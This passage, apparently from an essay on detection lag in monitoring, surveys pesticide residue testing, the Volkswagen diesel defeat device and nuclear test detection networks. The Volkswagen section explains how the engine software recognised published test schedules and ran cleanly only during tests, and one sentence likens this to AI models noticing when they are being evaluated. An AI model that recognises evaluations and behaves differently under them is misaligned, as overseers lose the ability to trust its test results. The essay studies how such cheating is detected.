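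Chemists did not immediately trust the electron capture detector. *Comparison of Laboratory Techniques for the Determination of Pesticide Residues in Milk* (1963) rejected the fly test as insensitive and unspecific, and found that the official colour method gave variable results and missed low levels. It recommended Mills's paper method as a quick, practical screen and described electron capture as promising but not fully developed. When several laboratories compared the chromatographic methods, electron capture gave the lowest readings. The highest tended to come from another gas chromatography detector, which measured the chlorine in each pesticide but required a skilled analyst.

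Such differences mattered because American regulators at the time allowed no DDT in milk. The practical limit was therefore the smallest amount a laboratory could reliably detect, so a more sensitive test made the rule stricter without any change in the law. By 1965, gas chromatography was the most popular technique in residue analysis, according to Cook and Williams.

### Unexplained peaks and the discovery of PCBs

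In 1964 Sören Jensen, a chemist in Stockholm, began measuring DDT in Swedish wildlife with the new detector. His results contained extra peaks that matched no pesticide he knew. He also found the unknown substances in eagle feathers from a museum, including some from 1944. DDT was not yet in general use in Sweden then, so a pesticide introduced after the war could not explain them.

In 1966 Jensen identified the substances as polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), industrial chemicals used mainly in electrical equipment. Companies had produced them commercially since 1929, so the method lag for PCBs in the environment was about 37 years. Doctors described illness among exposed factory workers in the 1930s, but nobody seems to have looked for PCBs in wildlife or food.

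Jensen found PCBs because the detector reacts to almost any chemical rich in chlorine, which was also why it gave so many false signals. The older colour test reacted only to DDT, so it avoided most of these signals but could never have revealed an unknown pollutant. Peaks from PCBs overlapped with those from DDT and its breakdown products, so some laboratories had probably reported PCBs as DDT.

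The museum feathers allowed retrospective testing, as frozen urine later did for doping. The feathers showed that the pollution had begun at least two decades before anyone could recognise it.

### One test for each pesticide

In 1954, Congress passed the Miller Amendment, which changed how the United States set limits, known as tolerances, for pesticide residues. A company that wanted a tolerance had to submit data on toxicity and residues and describe the analytical method it had used. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over setting tolerances from FDA in 1970, while FDA continued to enforce them for most foods.

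By the 1980s, the submitted method had to be able to measure the pesticide at the proposed tolerance in the food concerned. Requiring a test before sale should have removed most of the method lag. Unless EPA exempted it from the tolerance requirement, a new pesticide could not legally leave residues on food until its maker had provided a way to measure them.

But separate methods for each pesticide are impractical for routine screening. Cook and Williams counted 300 to 400 chemicals registered for use on food in 1965 and pointed out that a chemist could not know which of them to look for. A lettuce arrives without a record of what the farmer sprayed on it, so a laboratory with 300 methods that each detect one chemical may have to run all of them to check it.

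Laboratories therefore prefer multi-residue methods, which find many chemically similar pesticides in one analysis. FDA staff told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that a test for a single pesticide usually took at least as long as a test for many (*Need to Enhance FDA's Ability to Protect the Public From Illegal Residues*, 1986). FDA generally used the manufacturers' methods only for special surveys, to confirm a finding, or where it knew or suspected that someone had misused a particular pesticide.

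Some of the submitted methods were also unsuitable for enforcement. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Pesticide Residues in Food* (1988), a study by a research agency of Congress, found that practical methods did not yet exist for some pesticides. It suggested that EPA require an independent laboratory to try out each method before the manufacturer submitted it. It also proposed that EPA require manufacturers to test whether a new pesticide would show up in a multi-residue method, and to adapt or develop one if necessary.

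### How much the multi-residue methods covered

FDA had five main multi-residue methods in the mid-1980s. GAO found that together they could detect 203 of 496 pesticides that might appear in food, or 41%. A typical sample was tested for fewer, because FDA laboratories normally used only one of the five methods. The broadest could detect 123 pesticides, a quarter of the total, and analysts did not always look for all of those. The following year, GAO testified to Congress that the method a laboratory chose often could not detect many of the pesticides recommended for the crop it was testing.

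The Office of Technology Assessment published newer figures from FDA, which divide the chemicals by their legal status.

| Type of chemical | Number | Detectable by the five methods | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pesticides with a tolerance | 316 | 163 | 52% |
| Pesticides with a temporary or pending tolerance | 74 | 10 | 14% |
| Pesticides without a tolerance | 56 | 25 | 45% |
| Breakdown products, impurities and related chemicals | 297 | 92 | 31% |

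The second row includes pesticides that were still on trial or awaiting approval, and their coverage was by far the lowest. FDA had built its methods around older pesticides, especially the persistent chlorinated ones that gas chromatography handles well. Many newer products broke down faster and dissolved more easily in water, which made them and their breakdown products harder to extract and detect. Not every chemical in the table occurs in food or poses a risk, so the gaps do not directly measure danger.

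The chemists Taylor and Thier (1979) complained in *Status Report on Clean-up and Determination Procedures* that some regulators were still testing for old pesticides after farmers had switched to others that the same methods could not detect. They thought real progress had more or less stopped in the mid-1960s and that analysts had spent a decade modifying the same basic ideas.

FDA replied to its critics that some of the missing pesticides were no longer on sale, left no residues or posed little risk. It also pointed to its low violation rate. Between 1979 and 1985, 2.9% of 67,504 samples of American food contained illegal residues. But the rate did not cover chemicals that FDA's tests could not detect. GAO identified 33 such pesticides that FDA's own risk ranking marked for continuous or periodic testing. In those seven years, FDA tested no American food for five of them.

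A positive result also often came too late. In 107 of the 179 violations that GAO reviewed, FDA removed none of the food from sale. The agency had no power to hold American produce while it waited for a court order, and fresh vegetables usually reached customers before the laboratory finished its tests.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that policy was a greater obstacle than science. It found that agencies had given new methods a low priority and lacked incentives to develop them. One reason was the low violation rate, so gaps in the data helped to justify not developing the methods that could fill them.

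### Glyphosate

Monsanto began selling the weedkiller glyphosate as Roundup in 1974. Its use grew rapidly in the 1990s, when farmers started planting maize and soybeans genetically engineered to resist it. They could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. By 2001 glyphosate was the most widely used pesticide in American agriculture.

FDA's multi-residue methods could not detect glyphosate. Gas chromatography requires a chemical to vaporise intact, and glyphosate does not. It also dissolves readily in water but hardly at all in the organic solvents that laboratories use to extract other pesticides. The Office of Technology Assessment had noted in 1988 that pesticides of this type might end up in the water that chemists threw away during analysis.

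Methods that tested only for glyphosate existed, and the law had required the manufacturer to provide one when it applied for a tolerance, the legal limit on residues. In 2011 a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) laboratory tested 300 soybean samples at EPA's request, partly because FDA was not testing for glyphosate. It found glyphosate in about 90% of them. The highest residue was 18.5 ppm, just below the tolerance of 20 ppm, according to GAO's *FDA and USDA Should Strengthen Pesticide Residue Monitoring Programs* (2014).

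FDA told GAO that processing probably reduced the residues in food made from maize and soybeans. It also estimated that introducing a glyphosate method in its six testing laboratories would cost about $5 million. For comparison, its whole pesticide programme had cost $13.7 million in 1985. GAO objected that FDA had not disclosed in its annual reports that it did not test for glyphosate, but did not argue that FDA was obliged to do so.

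Since 1993, FDA had rarely or never included six of the 25 most used pesticides in its regulatory monitoring. Glyphosate was one of the six. Another was paraquat, a weedkiller for which EPA had set limits in more than 110 foods. FDA cited an EPA assessment that found little risk from paraquat in the diet.

The FDA first ordered sampling of food for glyphosate on 11 February 2016, according to an internal memo (FDA 2017). Another internal record (FDA 2018) describes failed attempts to introduce one laboratory's method in the others. Chemists elsewhere in the agency developed a more robust method in the autumn and winter of 2016 and began a joint trial the following March, while part of the planned testing waited for three laboratories to get the method running.

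FDA's *Questions and Answers on Glyphosate* reports results for 879 samples of maize, soybeans, milk and eggs from fiscal years 2016 and 2017. About 59% of the maize and soybean samples contained glyphosate, the related weedkiller glufosinate, or both. None exceeded the limit for either chemical, and no milk or egg sample contained either one. FDA extended the testing to other foods in fiscal year 2018.

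The detection lag for glyphosate in FDA's programme was therefore about 42 years to the first tests and about 44 years to broader monitoring. Nearly all of this was deployment lag, since a method was available from early on. The absence of violations supports FDA's view that glyphosate had not been an urgent problem, at least in the four foods it tested first. But FDA could not have known this from its own monitoring before it began testing, and the highest soybean residue in 2011 was close to the limit.

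The public had to wait even longer. The FDA posted its report for fiscal year 2016 in October 2018, about two years after that year ended, according to its *Pesticide Residue Monitoring Program Reports and Data*.

### Coverage in the 2020s

The main technical change since the 1980s has been mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass and the fragments they break into. In The Analytical Scientist's *Gurus of Pesticide Residue Analysis* (2014), the German residue chemist Lutz Alder recalled that a method in the 1960s covered 5 to 20 pesticides. By the 1990s, gas chromatography with mass spectrometry covered about 400. Around 2000, laboratories began to combine mass spectrometry with liquid chromatography, which does not require the chemical to vaporise, and a single run could measure up to 600.

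FDA (2025) announced the publication of its newest annual report, the *Pesticide Residue Monitoring Program Fiscal Year 2023 Pesticide Report*, on 22 December 2025. According to the report, the agency's methods could detect 781 pesticides and industrial chemicals. The methods covered about 78% of the pesticides with a current or revoked tolerance, compared with 52% of those with a tolerance in 1988. The two groups differ slightly, but coverage has clearly improved. FDA now also acknowledges that it does not test for some approved pesticides and does not know how much exposure to them may occur.

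Meanwhile the number of samples FDA analyses has fallen, from about 15,000 in 1987 to 3,801 in fiscal year 2023. Each analysis now covers more chemicals, but FDA tests a much smaller share of the food supply. GAO calculated that in 2012 FDA tested about one in every 2,100 shipments of imported food. FDA does not choose its samples at random, so its violation rates cannot be applied to all food.

In 2023, 2.8% of American samples and 13.5% of imported samples contained illegal residues. Of the 348 imported samples with violations, 327 contained a pesticide for which EPA had set no tolerance in that food. The Miller Amendment could not have provided tests for these cases, because it requires a method only when someone asks for a tolerance. Multi-residue methods can still find such residues, and nearly 400 of the chemicals FDA can detect have no American tolerance at all.

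European countries test far more food, though the American figure leaves out testing by USDA and the states. Agence Europe's *Compliance with pesticide residue limits in foods remains high, according to EFSA* puts the European total for 2024 at more than 125,000 samples. Each year the EU also runs a coordinated programme in which all member countries test the same foods. Medina Pastor, Carrasco Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *The 2024 European Union report on pesticide residues in food*, found that 1.2% of the 9,842 samples in this programme broke the rules. EFSA (2026), the EU's food safety authority, reports that 3.3% of samples in the countries' own programmes exceeded a limit. Officials treated only 1.8% as violations because they allow for measurement uncertainty.

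European regulators have also addressed one weakness of the 1954 American rule. The Irish residue specialist Finbarr O'Regan told The Analytical Scientist that, where possible, a new pesticide should be detectable with a multi-residue method. Manufacturers therefore have to investigate whether laboratories can add it to their existing tests, as the Office of Technology Assessment proposed for the United States in 1988.

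Very water-soluble pesticides, such as glyphosate and paraquat, remain the hardest to monitor. Each usually needs its own method or one that detects only a few related chemicals. Alder estimated in 2014 that testing for one often cost 100 times as much per pesticide as a multi-residue analysis. European laboratories tested 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples for these and a few other difficult groups than for simpler pesticides.

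## Diesel cars that recognised the emissions test

From model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that recognised the official emissions test and ran cleanly during it, but polluted far more on the road. Portable equipment could already measure exhaust from a moving vehicle, and American rules required such checks for truck engines. Nobody routinely used it on cars, so the cheating went undetected for six to seven years.

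### The test on rollers

The pollutants were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form when an engine burns fuel in air and can harm health. Before selling a new model in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that the model meets EPA's emission limits. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) describes the test. The car's wheels rest on rollers that imitate the resistance of a road. A driver follows a second-by-second speed schedule while tubes carry the exhaust to sampling bags for analysis. The main schedule imitates city driving, takes about 31 minutes and covers just under 18 km.

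The EPA publishes the schedule so that every car is tested under the same conditions and any laboratory can repeat the result. Real roads are much less consistent. On one Los Angeles motorway route, researchers averaged 78 km/h outside the rush hour and 42 km/h during it. But a published schedule also lets a manufacturer work out what the car's sensors will register during a test.

American law bans defeat devices, meaning any part of the design that makes the pollution controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet. It allows exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage.

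### How the software inferred a test

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the software that controlled Volkswagen's diesel engines. When the engine started under ordinary conditions, the software assumed that a test might be under way and ran the pollution controls fully. It then compared the drive with the official test schedules and, once the drive no longer matched any of them, switched to settings that produced more NOx. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, had written the code and that Volkswagen had enabled it.

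Volkswagen's software had to detect nearly every emissions test, because if it classified a test as an ordinary trip, the car could fail and expose the scheme. It could produce many false positives, since a car wrongly switched into test mode only ran cleanly for a while. This tolerance for false positives made the detection task much easier.

When the emissions controls ran fully, some of the cars had to burn extra fuel every few minutes to clear the trap that stored NOx. Contag and colleagues also cite a legal complaint by New York's attorney general, which alleges that the soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use if the controls had run fully, although the rules required 120,000.

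### Three cars on Californian roads

In 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that diesel cars in Europe emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. That finding led the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, to commission West Virginia University to run road tests in the United States. According to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the first contact came in November 2012, and the university received about $69,000 for the work.

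Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars by connecting a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) to each car's exhaust pipe and driving fixed routes. These included a motorway, city streets and a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres. The report did not name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two with high emissions, cars A and B, as Volkswagens. Both had the same engine, but car A used a NOx trap and car B injected urea into the exhaust to break NOx down. Car C was heavier and also used urea.

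The table gives average emissions as multiples of the legal limit, 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Test | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Official city schedule, on rollers | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| City, San Francisco | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

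Both Volkswagens emitted no more than half the limit on the rollers and at least eight times the limit on every road route. The researchers started each road route with a warm engine, which should have lowered the road figures because pollution controls work worst when cold.

Faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation. The same model of portable unit gave readings close to the limit for car C on three of its four routes. The researchers had also run the unit alongside the laboratory's instruments with car B on the rollers. The unit measured 0.015 grams per kilometre over the official schedule and the laboratory measured 0.018, so if anything the unit read slightly low. The cars did not seem to be broken either, since none showed a fault code and both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory.

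The researchers also drove car B from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, a trip of almost 4,000 km. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed. The pollution controls could therefore work outside the laboratory.

These results did not prove that anyone had cheated. Car C also emitted almost ten times the limit on the mountain road. Thompson and colleagues suggested ordinary reasons why car B might do worse than car C, such as a catalyst that was too small or a setting that saved urea so that owners refilled it less often. They also warned against drawing conclusions about other vehicles from a sample of three.

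Establishing the cause took another 16 months. EPA and the California Air Resources Board followed up the road results with investigations and tests. Volkswagen admitted to the software only after the agencies made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. On 18 September 2015 EPA issued a formal notice of violation. It covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen later said that 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software. By January 2017 the American case had led to $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties.

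### Earlier defeat devices

Regulators had known about this kind of cheating for decades. The EPA announced in 1972 that it would refuse to approve cars with defeat devices, and in 1974 it acted against Volkswagen, which had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars.

A closer precedent involved General Motors. From 1991 to 1995, the engine computers in some Cadillacs used a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. EPA ran its tests with the air conditioning off at the time, so its tests did not detect the increase. Contag and colleagues report that the company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

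The largest earlier case concerned trucks. In 1998 seven manufacturers of heavy diesel engines settled with the US government over 1.3 million engines, which according to the EPA emitted up to three times the permitted NOx. The official test imitated stop-and-go city traffic. At motorway speeds the engines switched to a mode that saved fuel but produced more NOx, as Truckinginfo's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* explains. Caterpillar settled but denied the violations, according to its agreement in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Consent Decree* (2013).

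The settlements changed how truck emissions were monitored. Kappanna (2015), in *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software*, traces the emission standards for truck engines in everyday use to those settlements. Manufacturers then had to test engines on the road with portable equipment.

For cars, EPA relied on disclosure and more laboratory tests. In 1998 it told manufacturers to report and justify every device that altered the pollution controls. Over the years it also increased the number of driving schedules in its tests from one to five, adding fast driving, hot weather and cold weather. But manufacturers could lie in their disclosures, and the new schedules were as public as the first, so Volkswagen's software could check for those too. Contag and colleagues found versions of the software that compared a drive with seven test profiles, and later versions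 that used ten.

Checks on used cars had the same weakness. From 2004 manufacturers had to test privately owned cars after about 10,000 and 50,000 miles, which could reveal worn-out pollution controls. They ran these tests on rollers too, so a car with a defeat device could pass them for its whole life.

### Why EPA did not test cars on the road

EPA later gave its Inspector General three reasons for missing the fraud. Diesels were a very small share of American cars and did not seem to need special attention, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, and EPA's own checks used only the standard schedules. Outside experts agreed that there had been no clear warning sign. They had assumed that heavy American penalties would deter manufacturers.

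The small number of diesels explains why EPA did not build a large programme for them, but the agency could still have tested a few on the road. The West Virginia study cost little and needed only three cars. The European findings from 2011 were also a warning, although they did not single out Volkswagen. A fairer defence of EPA is that road tests are hard to turn into a legal standard. Traffic, hills, weather and driving style all change the result, so a regulator has to decide which trips count before it can fail a car.

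No law required EPA to use portable equipment on cars, and the agency saw no need to until the scandal broke. In September 2015 it told manufacturers it might test any car under any conditions drivers could reasonably encounter. It now varies the standard test schedules, invents new ones and measures emissions on the road. Unannounced variations remove the cues that a defeat device relies on, and might also remove those that AI models use to notice they are being evaluated. EPA soon found another case with the new tests, and in January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in diesel Jeeps and pickup trucks from model years 2014 to 2016.

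If the first 2009 models went on sale in 2008, as is usual, the American detection lag ran from 2008 to 2015. The whole lag was in deployment, because the method was already in use for trucks before the first of these cars was sold.

### What road tests and code analysis can detect

Europe acted more slowly than the United States, although it had more evidence. ICCT (2014) combined the American measurements with European ones, for a total of 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. A European Parliament text published by Greens/EFA, a political group in the Parliament, gives the average result as about seven times the EU's newest NOx limit. The text criticises the European Commission for not questioning how member states enforced the rules in light of such findings.

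After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to the University of Michigan. Many manufacturers did not deny that their cars reduced the pollution controls on the road, but argued that the exception for protecting the engine allowed it. A portable unit can measure whether a car emits too much, but not why it does so or whether the reason is legal.

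Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched for Volkswagen's test-recognition code, ran it on 926 versions of engine software, and found a potential defeat device in 406. Some of the versions were years old, so the program could test software retrospectively. But like an antivirus signature, it could find only variants of a design that the researchers already understood. They found a different device in a Fiat by studying the code themselves. The 406 hits do not show what share of cars cheated, because one model can have many software versions and the researchers took whatever versions they could get.

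### On-road testing in the EU

The EU had chosen its remedy before the scandal. According to *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (European Court of Auditors, 2019), the Commission set up a working group in 2011, which decided in October 2012 to add a road test with portable equipment. The scandal then sped up the legislation.

In the real-driving emissions test, a car drives through towns, on rural roads and on motorways in ordinary traffic. Its average NOx emissions must stay below a limit both for the whole trip and for the urban part. Sources usually give September 2017 as the date the test became binding for new models, though a table by the auditors gives September 2018. It applied to all new cars from September 2019. Contag and colleagues found comparisons with the official test schedules in Volkswagen software dating back to May 2007. If cars with that software reached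 the road soon afterwards, the European lag was 10 or 11 years.

The road limit was looser than the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. The Commission first proposed 128, but the final rules allowed 168, more than twice the laboratory limit, until the end of 2020. The next stage lowered the road limit to 114.4, which is 43% above the laboratory limit to allow for the lower accuracy of portable equipment.

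Manufacturers can also learn the boundaries of a road test. The European test excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C, so a car could meet the limit during the test but pollute heavily in those conditions. The EU therefore added checks on cars already in use, including surprise tests and tests outside the normal boundaries. Independent organisations may also run tests, although the auditors expected the cost to limit how many do.

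### Whether road and laboratory figures now agree

The gap has narrowed considerably for NOx. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had passed the road test, which meant emitting no more than 168 milligrams per kilometre. Two earlier generations of diesels had averaged about 800 and 450 on the road. The improvement came mainly from better equipment, especially urea systems. However, these figures come from approval tests, and a car that passes may still emit twice the laboratory limit on the road. Manufacturers also recalled more than 10 million older cars, but the limited data available to the auditors suggested that the recalls had only a small effect on NOx.

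In the United States, ICCT (2020) still listed undiscovered defeat devices among the things that the available road data could not rule out.

The gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions grew for years without any need for a defeat device. Between 2001 and 2016 the official average for new European cars fell from 170 to 118 grams per kilometre, while estimates from drivers' fuel records fell only from 182 to 165. Estimated real emissions were therefore 7% above the official figure in 2001 and 40% above it in 2016. Some manufacturers exploited loose rules about details such as tyres, brakes and the weight of the test car.

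A stricter laboratory test replaced the old one from September 2017, and manufacturers soon had a reason to overstate carbon dioxide emissions instead of understating them. The EU planned to set future carbon dioxide targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 starting point, so high figures before then would make the targets easier to meet. In July 2018 the Commission reported that, for 114 newly approved vehicles, manufacturers had declared values 4.5% higher on average than those they had measured. It proposed calculating the starting point from the measured values. The EU also required new models to carry a device that records fuel consumption in everyday driving.

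## Nuclear tests: a detection network built before the first foreign bomb

The detection lag for foreign nuclear tests was negative, as it may be for gene doping. American aircraft were routinely sampling the air for bomb debris by April 1949, four to five months before the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August. The lag is measured from the first foreign test because the United States did not need a detector for its own tests. The American lead lasted only until countries began to explode bombs underground, where the debris stays in the rock.

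### The order of September 1947

For two years after the Second World War, no American agency was responsible for detecting another country's atomic bomb. The Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, raised the question in September 1946, and a committee reported on it the following June in the group's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1947). According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, the group's director expected a working system to take two years. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, thought that was too slow. Commission member Lewis Strauss went to the Navy secretary, who at first could not believe that nobody was watching for foreign tests.

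In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, ordered the Army Air Forces to build a system for detecting atomic explosions abroad, as Burr (2009) shows from declassified documents. The order came without money or any priority over other work, according to Northrup and Rock's 1966 account in the CIA's internal journal.

Critics doubted that the system was urgent. Intelligence estimates from 1948 and 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as a possible one. The Air Force's initial research programme required $30 million, but the Defense Department's research board cut this to $12 million and then to $6 million.

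In December 1947 a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs, expressed "grave doubts" about detecting distant explosions. Oppenheimer thought that a bomb exploded high in the air would leave particles too few and too small to collect. The following March Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of a small instrument company called Tracerlab, calculated that the vaporised bomb would condense into larger particles.

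During American weapon tests in the Pacific a few weeks later, aircraft collected usable debris thousands of miles away, while the seismic and acoustic instruments gave disappointing results. The method lag therefore ended in the spring of 1948, and regular flights from Alaska began a year later.

The United States could make its own reference standard by exploding a bomb, whereas the chemists who identified THG had needed a syringe. Physicists already knew how the debris decays. The Air Force paid for the flights and had weather aircraft that could carry the filters.

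### How debris reveals a bomb and its date

An atomic bomb splits uranium or plutonium nuclei into lighter ones, many of them radioactive. These fission products drift with the wind, and a paper filter on an aircraft can catch them. A Geiger counter shows whether the filter is unusually radioactive, but natural sources can also cause a high reading. A laboratory therefore dissolves the filter and separates the elements.

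Each radioactive isotope decays at its own fixed rate. Half of any quantity of molybdenum-99 decays in about 2.75 days, and half of any barium-140 in about 12.75 days. A bomb produces both at the same moment, in a ratio R₀ that scientists can measure in their own tests. Since molybdenum disappears faster, the ratio after t days is

R(t) = R₀ × 2^(−t/3.5),

where 3.5 comes from 1 / (1/2.75 − 1/12.75). If a sample contains a quarter of the original ratio, the explosion took place seven days earlier.

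The laboratory repeats the calculation with other isotopes. If they all give the same date, the material probably came from a bomb. A reactor makes fission products over weeks or months, so its isotopes would give different dates. The method stops working after several weeks, when too little of the short-lived isotopes remains to measure.

### Alert 112

On 3 September 1949 a weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska carrying a filter exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet. The filter's radioactivity measured 85 counts a minute, above the alert limit of 50, and a second filter from the same flight measured 153. This was the network's 112th alert. The first 111 had all been false, with causes such as volcanic eruptions and contaminated aircraft. So many false alarms were tolerable because laboratory analysis could rule them out before anyone told the president.

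The Air Force flew 92 special flights over the next two weeks and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. The Navy found debris in rainwater, and British aircraft found more near Scotland. Tracerlab had not yet calibrated its measurements for neptunium, so Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, irradiated material over a weekend to provide a standard. The debris indicated a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell, much like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

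Invention & Technology reports that Tracerlab dated the Soviet explosion to within an hour, but the Air Force's official analysis, which Burr describes, gave only a range of 27 to 30 August. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, 25 days after it happened. Three days before the announcement, a CIA paper still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet test.

### How nearly the network came too late

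The intelligence estimates would have been a poor guide to when to start building the network. A network planned for mid-1953 would have missed the first Soviet test by almost four years, and even one planned for mid-1950, the earliest date analysts considered possible, would have been about ten months late.

The method also had little backup. Nobody found a seismic or acoustic signal from the test at the time. A later re-examination of the acoustic records found weak signals at two stations, which helped establish the place, time and size of the explosion, but without the debris no one would have known to look so closely. The Air Force had lowered the alert limit from 100 counts to 50 only on 1 August. Under the old limit, the first filter would not have triggered an alert, though the second would have.

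The Soviet leaders did not know that the United States had such a system, so they had no reason to choose a test method that would evade it. An underground explosion might have been beyond Soviet engineers at the time, but it would have kept the debris out of the air, and the seismic instruments of 1949 probably could not have made up for the missing debris.

Northrup and Rock add that a review panel recommended cutting the programme's research just as the debris was arriving. By 16 September the research board had ordered further spending to stop, and Air Force officials had to persuade its chairman to reverse the order.

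### Tests move underground

On 19 September 1957 the United States exploded Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton bomb (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT), in a tunnel in Nevada. The rock contained all the debris. Brown and Bethe, two American physicists, warned that a technique designed to avoid fallout might also be the best way to hide a test. Distant instruments could detect such a test only by its seismic waves, and proof would require finding and sampling the radioactive remains underground.

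The main difficulty was telling explosions from earthquakes. About 20 earthquakes of magnitude 4.2 or more occur on an average day, according to Scientific American's *Seismic Sentries*. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, so it produces strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground, and relatively weak shear waves, which move it from side to side. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves and, according to *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, a wave pattern that varies with direction.

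Depth is another clue, because many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can bury a bomb. But seismologists need clear recordings from several stations to work out the depth and the pattern, and a small event may rise above the background noise at only one or two.

In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville describes how experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They concluded that a network of control posts could police a test ban, and proposed 160 to 170 posts on land. However, they had seismic measurements from only one underground test, Rainier.

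That October the United States exploded more bombs underground, in a series called Hardtack II. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a scientist telling officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from Rainier. The new data also showed that the experts had overestimated what their network could do. The sample used as the reference standard had been too small, and politicians had already begun treaty talks based on it.

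The American government asked a panel of scientists how to restore the network's estimated performance without adding manned posts. The U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* still relied only on the Rainier and Hardtack II tests. The panel's work led to Project Vela Uniform, a large military research programme that funded better instruments, more test explosions and a standard network of about 120 seismic stations in some 60 countries. The stations also recorded earthquakes, which helped earthquake research.

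Meanwhile, physicists had found that they could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. A bomb in solid rock crushes the rock around it, but if the cavity is large enough, the gas pushes on the walls more gently and sends out much weaker seismic waves. Time reported in 1960 that experts had unanimously told Congress that concealment was advancing faster than detection.

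The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where existing instruments could detect them, but not underground. Richards and Zavales write that seismic methods were generally seen as inadequate at the time. Inspectors could have resolved doubtful cases, but the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Better seismology might have narrowed that gap by leaving fewer cases to inspect.

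The lag for underground tests ended gradually, as seismologists became able to identify smaller explosions. Measured from the first Soviet underground test in 1961, it was probably about a decade for explosions of several kilotons. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, written after a new round of talks began in 1977, argued that the technical means to police even small tests existed and that the remaining obstacles were political. Governments did not agree on a treaty banning all nuclear explosions until 1996.

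### The network under the 1996 treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), based in Vienna, runs the International Monitoring System. The treaty provides for 321 stations of four kinds, plus 16 laboratories.

| Method | Stations planned | What it detects |
|---|---:|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves through the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |
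| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound from explosions in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |

In February 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities had CTBTO certification. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, gave the network's threshold as about 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, in a statement from CTBTO (2026). A common rule of thumb for explosions in hard rock is

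m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y),

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. An explosion of 500 tonnes would have a magnitude of about 4.2.

The network has detected all six of North Korea's tests. The first, on 9 October 2006, had a magnitude of 4.2, close to the detection threshold. Stations later picked up radioactive xenon, a gas that can escape through cracks in rock, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. They detected no xenon after the 2009 test but found it again after the 2013 test.

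This is a good record, but North Korea announced its first test in advance and declared all six, so the record provides little evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a country tried to hide. Events that are hard to classify have at least become rare. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) put them at fewer than about one a year, few enough for inspectors to visit.

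But inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Inspection, the method for resolving doubtful cases, has existed on paper for 30 years, so its deployment lag is censored, meaning that it has not ended and its full length is unknown.

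### The disputed event of 22 June 2020

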